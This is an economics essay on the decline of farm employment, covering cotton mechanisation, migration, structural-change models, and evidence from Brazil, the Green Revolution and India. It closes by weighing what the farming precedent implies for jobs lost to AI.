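Grove and Heinicke's weakest results are those for outside wages. Two versions of their model imply that better jobs elsewhere increased hand picking, which makes little sense. Outside wages and cotton yields were both highest in the West, which makes their effects hard to separate in the model. When they limited the single equation to the later years, outside wages explained 14 per cent of the decline. When they used estimates from other research of how workers and employers respond to pay, machines accounted for 32 per cent, cotton prices for 13 and outside wages for 10.

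None of these figures includes the Soil Bank, which made federal payments for idling cotton land in 1956–58 and again in 1964. Other things being equal, hand picking fell by at least 14 per cent in those years, so government policy as well as machines pushed workers out of the fields.

Falling demand for pickers very probably mattered more than outside wages after 1949, though the exact shares are uncertain. In the 1940s, by contrast, the war drew workers away and growers worried about shortages. Peterson and Kislev's longer period includes those years, which may partly explain why they found such a strong pull from outside wages. The economic historian Gavin Wright describes a decade of pull in the 1940s followed by a decade of push in the 1950s, which fits the evidence better than either explanation alone.

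### When workers left first

Planters could also mechanise because workers had left. In 1927 the Mississippi broke through its levees in 145 places and flooded 26,000 square miles. The Red Cross set up refugee camps, but local planters largely controlled them. Guards forced Black men to work on the levees and beat those they caught trying to leave, and planters could apply to have their workers sent back. Many Black families still left for good.

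Hornbeck and Naidu followed 163 counties in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Tennessee from 1900 to 1970, comparing flooded counties with dry ones in the same state. Between 1920 and 1930, the Black share of the population fell by 14 per cent in a fully flooded county relative to a dry one, equivalent to a fall from 50 per cent to 43, and it had not recovered decades later. Among people they could trace in both the 1920 and 1930 censuses, about a quarter of Black residents of dry counties had left their state, and the share was 18 percentage points higher in flooded counties. White residents were no more likely to leave flooded counties than dry ones.

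Planters then turned to machinery. In 1930 the value of farm equipment was about the same in the two groups of counties, after allowing for earlier differences. By 1940 it was between 46 and 81 per cent higher in flooded counties, depending on the controls, and the gap persisted until 1970.

The equipment gap between flooded counties and others widened over time. If flooded counties had simply been replacing destroyed equipment, the gap should have been largest just after the flood and narrowed as other counties replaced their own machines. Counties near other large southern rivers, where there was no such flood, showed no similar change. The result also holds after allowing for New Deal spending, though some doubt remains because planters everywhere were dismissing tenants in the 1930s.

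Total population hardly changed in the flooded counties because white people moved in as Black people left. Planters had lost their cheapest workers, who also had the fewest rights, and the replacements presumably cost more. Planters did not welcome the change. Land values might have jumped after the flood if planters had expected machines to make them richer, but no jump occurred.

The end of the bracero programme, an agreement under which Mexican men worked on American farms for a season at a time, is a second test. According to Heinicke and Grove's *Labor Markets, Regional Diversity, and Cotton Harvest Mechanization*, white residents, Latino migrants and braceros made up the cotton workforce in the West, while Black and white residents did most of the picking in the South. The government ended the programme in 1964, hoping to raise farm wages and employment for workers already in the country.

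Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2018), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor*, compared states according to how much they had relied on braceros. Farms lost almost half a million workers, and a model in which growers keep the same crops and methods predicts higher wages where the loss was greatest. The study found no labour-market effect distinguishable from zero, though the result does not rule out a small gain in wages. The most likely explanation is that growers bought machines or switched to crops that needed less labour.

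This is less informative about cotton than about other crops, because the average western state was already picking more than 90 per cent of its cotton by machine by about 1962, before the braceros left. Heinicke and Grove note that the bracero programme had slowed the spread of the mechanical picker in the West while it lasted, as one would expect if a ready supply of workers made machines less attractive.

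Yang (2024), in *Time to Accumulate*, applied the same idea to the whole South between 1940 and 1970. Southern counties had sent earlier migrants to different northern places, some of which later attracted many more newcomers than others. Yang used these old links to isolate departures caused by conditions in the North. Counties with stronger links to growing destinations later had fewer farm workers and more tractors, while farm output changed relatively little. Manufacturing employment was also about 8 per cent higher for each standard deviation of exposure to those destinations. The links might reflect other differences between counties, although Yang controls for many of these differences.

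Machines and migration reinforced each other. When workers left a county for Chicago, farmers there could buy machines to replace them, and would then need fewer of the workers who remained.

### Those who left and those who stayed

About six million Black people and even more white people left the South between 1910 and 1970. Most would have left even without the cotton picker. Heinicke estimated in 1994 that the machine alone caused at most a quarter of Black migration in the 1950s.

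Northern wages were higher, but few migrants went straight from a cotton field to a factory. The cities they moved to became more segregated as they arrived, which made it harder to find good schools, housing and work. Black unemployment also rose relative to white unemployment. None of the studies of the cotton-picking machine follows individual workers into their next jobs, so they can't show how many displaced workers ended up better off.

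Racial discrimination had limited Black farm workers' choices long before the cotton-picking machine arrived. Southern states spent much less on Black schools than on white ones, partly to keep farm workers from leaving. Southern textile mills hired very few Black workers until the mid-1960s, so white families who gave up cotton farming could often find factory work nearby when Black families could not.

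People with more schooling were more likely to move north. Some displaced pickers moved to small southern towns or stayed where they were with little work. French similarly found that mechanisation in the 1910s did not make farmhands more likely to leave their home counties. When Grove and Heinicke wrote in 2003, the old cotton belt still had some of the worst rural poverty in the country.

The machine may have helped Black southerners politically. Lee Alston and Joseph Ferrie argue that planters had opposed federal welfare programmes because they wanted workers to depend on planters instead, and that southern politicians dropped much of this opposition once machines could pick the crop. Grove and Heinicke think mechanisation also weakened resistance to civil rights laws. These long-run benefits are plausible, but they were of little use to families that had just lost their work and houses.

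Public money paid for much of the change. The Research and Marketing Act of 1946 doubled federal funds for agricultural research, and government scientists worked with manufacturers to adapt cotton production to machine picking. They bred suitable plants, developed weedkillers and chemicals that removed the leaves before harvest, and improved the equipment for cleaning machine-picked cotton. From 1947, farmers and researchers met every year to share results.

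In discussing whether workers were pushed or pulled out of cotton picking, Peterson and Kislev wrote that if machines had driven them out, the research establishment and the machinery companies shared responsibility for the social costs. Consumers and growers gained substantially from cheaper cotton, and some of that gain could have paid for helping the pickers. Proposals to retrain displaced farm workers or help them move went to Washington, but none became law. From the 1970s the federal government did fund such help for workers who had lost their jobs to imports.

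## How economists explain why workers left farming

The cotton studies separate push from pull for one crop in one region. Since the 1950s, economists have also looked for a general explanation, because most workers have left farming in every country that has grown rich, regardless of which crops it grew or which machines it adopted first.

### Surplus labour and the treadmill

In 1954 the economist W. Arthur Lewis argued that farms in poor countries had more workers than they needed. Suppose a family of five grows 100 sacks of rice and each person eats 20. If one leaves for a factory, the other four work a little longer and still grow 100 sacks. A factory that pays slightly more than the value of 20 sacks can therefore hire as many people as it likes without reducing the country's food supply. The owners reinvest their profits and hire more people at the same low wage until the surplus of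 farm workers runs out. After that turning point, each departure reduces farm output and wages start to rise.

In Lewis's account, the growth of factories draws workers off farms, and farm machinery plays no part. Theodore Schultz challenged the assumption of surplus labour in 1964 with evidence from the influenza epidemic of 1918–19, which killed roughly 8 per cent of India's farm workforce. If many workers had been surplus, the survivors should have sown as much land as before, but the sown area fell by nearly 4 per cent. Amartya Sen replied that the deaths were spread unevenly, so one family could lose its only ploughman while its neighbours still had people to spare.

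In 1958, the American farm economist Willard Cochrane described a "treadmill" that pushes some farmers out of farming. Suppose wheat sells for $2.00 a bushel and costs $1.80 to grow. A new method cuts the cost to $1.50, so the first farmers to adopt it earn 50 cents a bushel instead of 20. Others follow, the harvest grows, and the price drops to $1.60. Farmers using the new method now earn 10 cents a bushel, less than the 20 they started with, and those using the old one lose 20 cents. Farmers who are losing money have to adopt the new method or sell their land, often to a neighbour who adopted early. The cycle repeats when another method comes along.

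The treadmill explanation assumes that demand for food hardly responds to price. It therefore fits American farming between the world wars better than it fits the reaper era, when the number of buyers grew almost as fast as the wheat crop.

### A fixed need for food

The simplest model of the whole process has one assumption about demand, which is that each person needs a fixed amount of food and wants no more. Call that amount *c*, measured per member of the workforce so that it covers children and the old. Each farm worker grows *A* units. In a closed economy, the food grown has to equal the food eaten:

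A × farm workers = c × all workers

Dividing both sides by *A* and by the number of all workers gives the farm share:

farm share = c ÷ A

If *c* is 1 and a farm worker grows 1.5 units, two-thirds of the workforce has to farm. At 3 units the share falls to a third, and at 30 units to about 3 per cent. Each doubling of output per farm worker halves the share, so the early doublings move far more people out of farming than the later ones.

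American figures fit this surprisingly well. On Hayami and Ruttan's estimates, output per male farm worker grew 6.6-fold between 1880 and 1960. Starting from Lebergott's farm share of 51.3 per cent in 1880, the model predicts:

51.3% ÷ 6.6 ≈ 7.8%

The actual share in 1960 was 8.1 per cent. The formula is true by definition if *c* simply means farm output per member of the workforce, so the close fit is not strong evidence for it. In these figures, *c* rose by only about 4 per cent in eighty years, although Americans became several times richer.

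Gollin (2014), in *Agriculture and Structural Change*, points out that in closed-economy models like this one, a successful programme to improve farming reduces agriculture's share of jobs and national output, so a naive evaluation could miss what farming had contributed.

A fixed need for food is too strict, since people eat somewhat more, and more expensively, as they grow richer or as food gets cheaper. Adding both effects gives a formula for yearly growth rates:

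change in farm share ≈ (income elasticity × income growth) + (price elasticity × fall in food's relative price) − growth in output per farm worker

The income elasticity is the percentage by which people buy more food when their income rises by one per cent. Engel's law puts it below 1. Suppose both elasticities are 0.3, incomes grow by 2 per cent a year, food gets 1 per cent cheaper relative to other goods, and output per farm worker grows by 3 per cent:

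(0.3 × 2) + (0.3 × 1) − 3 = −2.1 per cent a year

At that rate the farm share halves in 33 years.

### When food crosses borders

Trade can reverse this result, so that better farming increases the share of workers on farms. Suppose a small region sells rice and cloth at world prices of $1 a sack and $1 a yard. One more worker adds 10 sacks on a farm or 10 yards in a mill, so both jobs pay $10. Then, with better seed, one more farm worker adds 12 sacks. In a closed economy the extra rice would lower its price, but here farmers can sell all of it for $1 a sack and offer workers $12. People leave the mill for the fields until the land is so crowded that one more worker again adds only 10 sacks.

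Matsuyama (1991), in *Agricultural Productivity, Comparative Advantage and Economic Growth*, the working paper behind an influential 1992 article, adds that factories become more productive as they gain experience. In his model of a closed economy, productive farms free workers for industry and growth speeds up. In his model of an open economy, productive farms keep workers out of industry, so factories gain less experience. A country with less productive farms therefore grows faster.

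Trade helps to explain why the number of American farm workers kept rising until 1910, when some of their crop was feeding Britain, and why Britain could manage with so few farmers. But farming's share of American workers still fell, so exports slowed the decline without reversing it. The United States was also too large to keep selling more grain without lowering the price. Because the world as a whole cannot export food, trade affects where farmers live much more than how many the world needs.

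### Reading push and pull from prices

In *Structural Change Out of Agriculture*, Alvarez-Cuadrado and Poschke (2011) use the price of farm goods relative to manufactured goods to distinguish workers being pushed out of farming from workers being pulled into industry. They attribute the push to better farm technology combined with Engel's law, and the pull to better industrial technology.

The two have opposite effects on the relative price. If workers can move freely between farms and factories, a day's work has to earn about the same in both, and goods exchange according to the labour they take:

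| | Sacks per farm worker | Yards per factory worker | Price of a sack |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | 10 | 1 yard |
| Farms improve (push) | 20 | 10 | ½ yard |
| Factories improve (pull) | 10 | 20 | 2 yards |
| Both improve | 20 | 20 | 1 yard |

When factories become more productive, farmers have to match the higher industrial wage. Food becomes more expensive relative to manufactured goods, households spend more of their new income on those goods, and farmers look for ways to manage with fewer workers.

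Alvarez-Cuadrado and Poschke applied a model with both channels to 12 industrialised countries, using data that go back to the nineteenth century. Pull dominated until 1920 and push after 1960. Pull also mattered more in countries at an early stage of the move out of farming. The importance of pull was a surprise, because farm productivity had been the main driver in most of the recent models.

The early result agrees with the evidence on individual workers. French roughly estimated that mechanisation accounted for at most 9 per cent of American exits from farming in the 1910s, and migration from English villages peaked when farm wages were high. The period between 1920 and 1960 is harder to classify because it includes the tractor, the Depression, the wartime boom and the first cotton pickers.

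Relative prices are an imperfect guide, however. They show only which sector improved faster, as the last row of the table illustrates. They also respond to trade. For example, British wheat prices fell after 1877 mainly because of imports, though the fall looks like push from better British farming. Government policy distorts prices too, but here it strengthens one of the findings. Many rich countries supported farm prices after 1960, which should have made push harder to detect, yet push was still found to be the stronger force.

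In *Business Cycle during Structural Change*, Storesletten, Zhao and Zilibotti (2019) found that in countries where farming was large and shrinking, farm employment fell during booms, while output per worker rose faster on farms than elsewhere. The move out of farming slowed in recessions. The United States followed the same pattern in the 1930s and 1940s. Even where machines were reducing the need for farm workers, the supply of other jobs seems to have determined how quickly people left.

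### Soy and maize in Brazil

Too many things change at once in a country to isolate the effect of a farm technology from its national history. In *Agricultural Productivity and Structural Transformation* (2016), Bustos, Caprettini and Ponticelli therefore compared thousands of Brazilian municipalities as two new farming methods spread through them.

One innovation was soy genetically engineered to resist a weedkiller. Farmers could spray the weeds without harming the crop, so they no longer had to plough before planting. Brazil legalised the seed in 2003, and by 2011–12 it covered 85 per cent of the country's soy land. Labour on soy farms fell from 29 workers per thousand hectares in 1996 to 17 in 2006. The other innovation was a second maize crop each year, grown after the summer harvest with fertiliser, weedkiller and careful timing. It had almost the same effect as adding land, and it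 needed workers to plant and harvest it.

In the model by Bustos and colleagues, each municipality can sell its crops elsewhere at a price it does not control, as in Matsuyama's open economy. Matsuyama's farms use only labour, so any improvement in farming draws workers in, but here farms also use land. A labour-saving method makes an extra worker more valuable to a farmer because each worker gets more done, but less valuable because the same land needs fewer workers. The second effect is larger, and farm jobs disappear, if the elasticity of substitution between land and labour is smaller than land's share of the value of output. This means labour cannot easily replace land. A land-saving method always increases the demand for farm workers in this model.

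Soy might have spread where factories were already drawing workers away, so comparing places by how much soy they planted could be misleading. The study instead used estimates from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization of how much each crop could yield under traditional and modern methods, given the local soil and climate. The difference between the two estimates shows where a new technique was likely to be profitable, regardless of what local farmers or factories were doing. The table gives the effect of one extra tonne per hectare of potential yield, after controlling for how rural, rich, literate and densely populated each municipality was in 1991.

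| Outcome | Soy | Maize |
|---|---|---|
| Farm output per worker, by value | +14% | −3% |
| Farm workers per hectare | −6% | +3% |
| Farm share of employment | −2.1 points | +0.6 points |
| Manufacturing share of employment | +2.1 points | −0.4 points |
| Number of manufacturing jobs | +20% | −4% |
| Manufacturing wages | −2.4% | +1.4% |

The employment effects went in opposite directions, as the model predicted. Bustos and colleagues note that the maize result matches earlier work on India by Andrew Foster and Mark Rosenzweig, who found slower factory growth in villages where crop yields had improved most.

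Some farm jobs disappeared because soy replaced other crops. In 2006, permanent crops such as coffee used 127 workers per thousand hectares, more than seven times as many as soy. The evidence conflicts on whether employment on soy farms also fell. A household survey that omits nine states shows a fall, but the farm censuses imply that employment rose from about 263,000 to 306,000 between 1996 and 2006, because the area under soy nearly doubled.

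The workers who left farming could find work in manufacturing, which gained about as large a share of employment as farming lost. About a third of the adjustment came from people moving to other municipalities. But manufacturing wages fell where soy advanced, as one would expect when displaced workers compete for jobs nearby. Bustos, Castro-Vincenzi and colleagues later found, in *Industrialization without Innovation*, that most of these workers were unskilled and went into the industries that needed the least skill. Manufacturing productivity grew more slowly in the regions where soy had gained most.

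Local services did not grow noticeably. The extra income from soy went largely to landowners, and most of them probably spent it elsewhere, since small family farms held only 15 per cent of the soy area. A comparison between municipalities cannot detect spending spread over the whole country, so the study may miss some of the jobs soy created.

Soy had a real but modest effect on the farm share of employment. Bustos and colleagues write that it can explain 24 per cent of the differences between municipalities in how fast the farm share fell. They mean that the share fell by an extra 0.24 standard deviations in a municipality one standard deviation more suited to the new soy. This amounts to about 6 per cent of the variance (0.24 squared), which is the more usual measure of how much a factor explains. The typical municipality was small and rural. When Bustos and colleagues weight municipalities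 by employment, so that cities count for more, the effect on the farm share is only a third as large.

### The Green Revolution

The maize result suggests that higher yields keep people on farms. But *Two Blades of Grass* (Gollin, Hansen and Wingender, 2021) found that, at the level of whole countries, higher yields led people to leave farming during the Green Revolution, when high-yielding crop varieties spread through the developing world from the mid-1960s.

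International research centres released improved wheat in 1965 and improved rice and maize in 1966, but did not release improved sorghum until 1983 or improved cassava until 1984. A country that grew mostly rice therefore benefited almost two decades before one that grew mostly cassava, for reasons that had little to do with its prospects. Gollin and colleagues estimated how much the new varieties raised each crop's yield by comparing it with the yields of crops that did not yet have new varieties. They then combined these estimates with data on what each country grew before the new varieties arrived. On this measure, the new varieties raised food-crop yields by 44 per cent between 1965 and 2010.

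Across 86 countries, a 10 per cent gain in yields from the new varieties reduced the farm share of employment by about 10 per cent, so a country with half its workers in farming would have fallen to about 45 per cent. By the same estimate, the full 44 per cent gain in yields would have cut the share by roughly a third. Farmers also harvested less land than they otherwise would have. Gollin and colleagues calculate that a ten-year delay to the Green Revolution would have left income per head in the developing world 17 per cent lower in 2010. About a fifth of the income gain came from slower population growth, which left more people of working age for each child.

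The market for food probably explains the difference from Brazil. A Brazilian municipality can sell extra maize to the rest of the country without affecting the price. Poor countries grow most of their own food, so a better harvest lowers food prices at home and fewer people need to farm. Whole countries therefore behave more like the closed economy in the simple model, even though they trade. Gollin and colleagues add that people in poor countries often move long distances when they leave farming, which studies of local labour markets can easily miss.

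The 10 per cent figure is uncertain, with a margin of error running from about 4 to 16 per cent. The estimate also compares much of Asia, which grew rice and wheat, with much of Africa, which depended on crops that scientists improved later. Several Asian countries were industrialising for other reasons in the same decades. Allowing for differences in yields before the new seeds barely changes the estimate, but this adjustment cannot rule out the influence of policies that changed at about the same time.

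In Japan, yields rose between 1880 and 1920 while farm labour fell very slowly, so farm labour may not respond to rising yields in the same way everywhere.

### Two trials in India

Randomised trials remove most of the doubt about cause, though on a much smaller scale. In *Mechanizing Agriculture*, Caunedo and Kala (2021) ran a lottery for machine-rental vouchers among about 7,100 farmers in 190 villages in the Indian state of Karnataka. The median farm there covers two acres, too small to justify buying a tractor. The vouchers paid for about a third of the machine hours an average farm used in a season. Winners were 30 percentage points more likely to rent from the company that ran the scheme, and used machines for an extra 1.4 hours per acre.

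The extra machine work all went into preparing the soil, but most of the labour saving came later in the season, in tasks people still did by hand. Deep, repeated ploughing leaves fewer weeds, and straight rows make the remaining work easier to supervise. The loss of hired work fell mainly on women, who do much of the weeding and harvesting. Families also spent less of their own time on the farm, especially the men who had been supervising hired hands. This freed them to earn more elsewhere, and their income from outside farming rose by 3.6 per cent, almost entirely in households that already had other work.

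The trial could not show what happened to wages because its lottery was among farmers within the same labour market. Brownstone (2025), in *Labor Market Effects of Agricultural Mechanization*, dealt with this by randomising whole villages in the neighbouring state of Telangana. The machine was a drum seeder, a cheap plastic device that a farmer rolls across a wet field to sow rice in rows. It replaces transplanting, in which women crouch in the mud for hours to set out seedlings by hand. The programme offered rentals and training in 205 villages.

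Only 4 per cent of farmers in those villages used a drum seeder, compared with 1 per cent elsewhere, but they tended to have more land. That was enough to cut the labour needed for transplanting by 7 per cent, and the piece rate fell by 6 per cent. If daily pay fell as much as the piece rate, the women's earnings from transplanting dropped by about 13 per cent:

0.93 × 0.94 ≈ 0.87

Yields did not fall, and farmers' profits rose by 6 to 8 per cent. Farmers who did not use the machine also gained, because they paid their transplanting workers less.

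A survey of 1,400 female workers found no sign that they quickly moved to other villages or other kinds of work. Only 2.5 per cent worked outside their own village in the main season, and transplanters in the programme villages said they wanted more days on a government job scheme than they could get. This is a clear case of workers being pushed out of farm work rather than drawn to better jobs, though the study covers too short a time to show whether the women found something better later. Lower wages also give farmers less reason to buy more machines. In Brownstone's model, a government scheme that employed half of the displaced workers would reduce the fall in wages only slightly, from 6.3 to 5.5 per cent, but would increase mechanisation by 30 per cent.

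### The children who never farmed

The number of farmers can also shrink without any adult changing jobs. In a hypothetical workforce of 100 people, 60 are farmers. Over a decade, 14 farmers and 6 other workers retire, and 20 young people start work, 8 of them in farming. That leaves 54 farmers. If another 6 leave farming in mid-career, the total drops to 48, and half of the fall is due to more farmers retiring than starting.

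Porzio, Rossi and Santangelo (2022), in *The Human Side of Structural Transformation*, found that new generations entering the labour market accounted for nearly half of the global decline in farm employment. The rest therefore came from changes that affected people already at work.

Porzio and Rossi argue in *Human capital growth* that schooling explains much of the difference between generations. In their account, younger people have skills that are worth more outside farming, which makes them less willing to stay. A link between schooling and leaving farming does not by itself show that schooling is the cause, because families who expect their children to leave have more reason to educate them. The researchers therefore compiled a record of policy reforms around the world, which supported their view that the generations differed in skills. An earlier paper, *Does Schooling Cause Structural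 Transformation?* (Porzio and Santangelo, 2019), used individual records from 49 countries and also concluded that the link was probably causal.

The growth of education and skills accounts for 40 per cent of the fall in farm employment if prices are held constant, and about 20 per cent if prices can adjust. When fewer people are willing to farm, food becomes more expensive and farm work pays better, which draws some workers back. The 20 per cent figure is the better guide to what would have happened to farm employment without the extra schooling.

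A shift out of farming between generations is easier on people than dismissal in middle age, but it isn't necessarily voluntary. A farmer's daughter may become a clerk because school gave her the choice, or because her brother's tractor left no farm work for her. Cohort figures alone cannot distinguish these reasons, and the evidence from reforms covers only the part of the shift due to schooling.

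## Whether new work will appear: the farming precedent in the AI debate

Most people who left farming, or never went into it, found other work. People who apply this history to artificial intelligence usually start from three premises: machines took over most farm jobs, people spent the money they saved on food on other things, and workers could supply those things better or more cheaply than machines could. They conclude that employment recovered as a result and should recover from AI too.

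Machines were only part of the reason workers left farming. The tractor explains about a quarter to two-fifths of the fall in American farm employment between 1910 and 1960, and before 1920 industrial jobs seem to have drawn workers away more than farm technology pushed them out. Many of the new jobs therefore existed before the old ones disappeared. Farming will be a less reassuring precedent than it looks if AI removes jobs before other employers are hiring.

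### Altman and Zuckerberg on farmers

At OpenAI's developer conference in October 2025, an interviewer asked the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, how a farmer of fifty years ago would see today's jobs. According to TechRadar's *Worried about AI taking your job?*, Altman replied that the farmer would probably not call them real work, since farming keeps people alive. Altman still expected people to find plenty to do. His remark is a good reason to distrust anyone who concludes that there will be no future jobs because they cannot imagine any, but it gives no positive reason to expect such jobs. Altman has sounded gloomier elsewhere, and *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), a survey of opinion for the Carnegie Endowment, lists him among the "alarmed".

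Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, wrote in the company's *The Future is for Everyone* in August 2026 that 90 per cent of people were farmers before the industrial revolution, and that technology freed them for other pursuits. He thinks people have an "infinite demand for new experiences" and expects AI to increase employment over time. His examples of future jobs include designers of custom toys and "personal biologists" who work out treatments for individual patients. He accepts that workers could have a difficult period if automation moves faster than they can learn new skills.

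The 90 per cent figure is too high, though the argument would work equally well with the right numbers. Even in the United States the share was about 74 per cent in 1800, and in England it was much lower. In another letter, Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, Zuckerberg dates the 90 per cent to only 200 years ago, when the American share was close to 70.

OpenAI and Meta both sell AI products and would lose if fear of unemployment led governments to restrict those products. Zuckerberg also argues that workers will have an easier time if everyone has a personal AI of the kind Meta is building than if companies that automate office work take the lead. His vision would mainly benefit Meta, according to 404 Media's *Mark Zuckerberg Posts Deranged 6,500-Word Essay About Giving Everyone AI Superintelligence*. Fore (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says the future will have an 'abundance of jobs'*, puts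 his fortune at $211 billion.

Pessimists can have commercial interests too. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei bets "pretty strongly" against AI following the farming pattern. He runs Anthropic, which sells AI models, and a warning that AI will soon do most jobs also advertises those models. None of these interests shows whether the premises are true.

### Demand for food and demand for software

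People bought only a little more food when it became cheaper. Software and scientific research may be different, because companies and governments may want much more of them if they cost less.

Suppose AI halves the human work that goes into a program and the price halves too. If the price elasticity of demand stays the same throughout the fall, the work left for people is:

2^elasticity ÷ 2

With an elasticity of 0.3, as in the earlier example for food, this comes to 0.62, so more than a third of the work disappears. With an elasticity of 1.5, it comes to 1.41, so programmers have 41 per cent more work.

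*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) provides the best evidence so far on AI's effect on software output. The study followed more than 100,000 developers from 2022 to 2026 on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who took up an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that write code alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

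| Measure of output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180 per cent and releases by only 30 per cent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to bottlenecks, because people still have to review code and decide what to ship. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and the human work that follows it is 0.25, which means that more of one makes up very poorly for a lack of the other. If the two count equally and both start at 1, an elasticity of 0.25 gives:

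output = (½ × AI⁻³ + ½ × human⁻³)^(−⅓)

If the human part stays the same, doubling AI's part raises output by 21 per cent, and increasing it without limit raises output by only 26 per cent. The equal weights are only illustrative, but the example shows why developers can remain necessary even when AI writes nearly all the code.

The bottleneck affects how software is made and is little guide to how much of it people want. To study demand, Demirer and colleagues looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps grew, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch did not. The extra apps may have been poor, or users may not have found them yet, and the data cannot distinguish between these explanations. People also have limited free time, much as they have a limited appetite for food.

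This is a weak test of whether cheaper software creates demand. Many apps were already free, and the study leaves out the software that companies write for their own use, where much of the unmet demand may be. It does suggest that the supply of consumer apps can increase greatly without the new apps quickly attracting users.

Demand could also move to something else, as it did when families spent less of their income on food. Wassily Leontief, a Nobel laureate in economics, considered this in a chapter of the National Research Council's *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), which the blog Fabius Maximus (2015) reproduces. He agreed that households spend more on services as they grow richer, but he thought this shift would have to slow once services made up most of the economy. He also thought computers were replacing people in services even faster than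 in factories.

Services already accounted for 81 per cent of British jobs in 2011, leaving little room for another move on that scale out of farms and factories. Work could still change a great deal within services, which range from nursing to accountancy. But a farm labourer could move to a job that no farm machine could do, while an office worker replaced by AI may find that it is replacing people in similar office jobs too.

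### New tasks and the 60 per cent figure

Economists often analyse automation with a framework that Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo set out in *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018). They treat production as a list of tasks. When machines take over a task, they displace the workers who did it, and labour's share of income falls. When somebody invents a task that people do better than machines, the share rises again. In the simplest case, buyers spend equally on every task:

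| | Tasks people do | All tasks | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| Machines take over four tasks | 6 | 10 | 60% |
| People get four new tasks | 10 | 14 | 71% |
| Machines do the new tasks instead | 6 | 14 | 43% |

Workers can gain even if no new tasks appear, because automation also makes the economy richer. If their share of income falls from 100 to 60 per cent, total income must grow by two-thirds for them to earn as much in total as before. If the machines are only slightly cheaper than the workers they replace, income grows by much less than that and workers lose.

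In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) measured how much new work has appeared. They built a database of job titles introduced over the past eight decades and linked it to American census records. About 60 per cent of workers in 2018 were in job specialties that did not exist in 1940.

People often repeat this figure in a stronger form, as Tawil does in writing that 60 per cent of jobs were in professions that did not exist in 1940. The figure counts specialties, which are narrower than professions. Medicine existed in 1940, but many of the specialties that doctors now practise did not, so some of the 60 per cent is old work that has become more specialised. The figure is still strong evidence that the economy keeps producing work that nobody had listed before, but it does not show that new work always makes up for lost work. Autor and colleagues found that inventions which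 complement workers raise demand for their labour, while inventions which automate tasks lower it. The harm from automation has grown in the last four decades, but the benefit from complementary inventions has not.

The new jobs also tend to go to different people. Autor and Thompson note in *Beyond Job Displacement* that factory workers who lost their jobs to automation rarely became programmers. The same was true of farming, where nearly half of the worldwide decline in employment came from new generations who never farmed.

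Autor and Thompson add that the effect on a job depends on which of its tasks a machine takes over. Accounting clerks and inventory clerks both did routine work that computers could do. In accounting, software took over the simpler tasks, such as filing and basic arithmetic. Fewer people were qualified for the difficult work that remained, so pay rose by 39 per cent over about four decades while employment fell by 32 per cent. In stockrooms, scanners and software took over the difficult tasks, such as tracking goods and calculating prices. More people could do the remaining work, so employment rose by 175 per cent and pay fell by 13 per cent. Counting jobs would therefore miss much of automation's effect on workers.

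### Workers and horses

The premise that displaced workers can do the new work better or more cheaply than machines was true of people who left farming, but not of horses. Leontief compared workers with horses in his 1983 chapter. Tractors and lorries took over the horses' work, and no other industry had a use for them. He saw no law of economics that guaranteed displaced workers a different result.

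In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979), Leontief had already used horses to warn that rising output per worker is poor evidence that workers are safe. He imagines dividing a constant harvest by a falling number of horses. If ten horses work 100 fields and tractors then replace nine of them, the number of fields per horse rises from 10 to 100. The last horse appears ten times as productive, even though its owner is about to sell it.

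Leontief did not think people would share the horses' fate, because they "can reason, and in our democratic society they can vote". Farm history gives some support to the idea that voting can protect people whose labour has lost its value. The New Deal's cotton payments went to landowners, while Black tenants, few of whom could vote, often lost their tenancies. Autor and Thompson worry that democracy might not last long if most citizens seemed to be living off the economy without contributing to it.

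A worker who owns shares in AI companies can lose a salary and still have an income. But about 60 per cent of the value that rich economies produce goes to labour, according to Autor and Thompson, and most people have little to sell besides their labour.

Another reply is that people, unlike horses, are customers, so companies would lose sales if workers lost their wages. This reply is weaker than it seems, because whoever receives the profits can spend them too, and being a customer protects people only while they have an income from somewhere.

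Leontief's own remedy was to share out the work. The average week in American manufacturing fell from 67 hours in 1870 to 42 in the mid-1940s. At 42 hours, the same total work occupies about 60 per cent more people than at 67:

67 ÷ 42 ≈ 1.6

The reassuring argument that new work will appear usually leaves out that there was enough work for everyone partly because each person worked less. The decline in working hours then stopped, and the working week was still 41.8 hours in 1977. Leontief proposed that governments shorten the week again and top up people's incomes.

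Leontief feared persistent unemployment, but it did not arrive, and American employment has grown by more than half since 1983. Autor and Thompson explain well why computers left so much for people to do. A programmer had to spell out every step, but people cannot spell out how they recognise a face or make a persuasive argument. Until recently, the main "tools" that could learn from experience were working animals. AI systems now learn from examples too, so Leontief's comparison may fit them better than it fitted the computers of his day.

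### Amodei's version of farm history

Amodei uses the same history as Altman and Zuckerberg to reach the opposite conclusion. In his account, better ploughs first made farmers more productive and raised their wages. Threshing machines and seed drills then took over whole parts of the job, but farmers did more of what was left, so their wages and perhaps their numbers kept rising. Farm employment collapsed only when combines and tractors did nearly all the work, and by then people could move to factories and later to offices.

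He explains the middle stage with a calculation. If machines do 90 per cent of a job, people can do ten times as much of the remaining 10 per cent. For all of them to stay in work, though, somebody has to want ten times the output. Threshing did not meet this condition. A horse-powered machine threshed about five times as much wheat per worker as a flail, but it did not make the harvest any larger:

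1 ÷ 5 = 20 per cent of the old threshing work

The other 80 per cent disappeared, along with much of the winter pay of labourers in southern England. Nobody has good wage series for parishes with and without machines, so pay in other seasons may have held up. High wages in the north of England do not support Amodei's case, because they came before the machines. The recent trial of rice seeders in Telangana did measure pay, and the piece rate for transplanting fell by 6 per cent.

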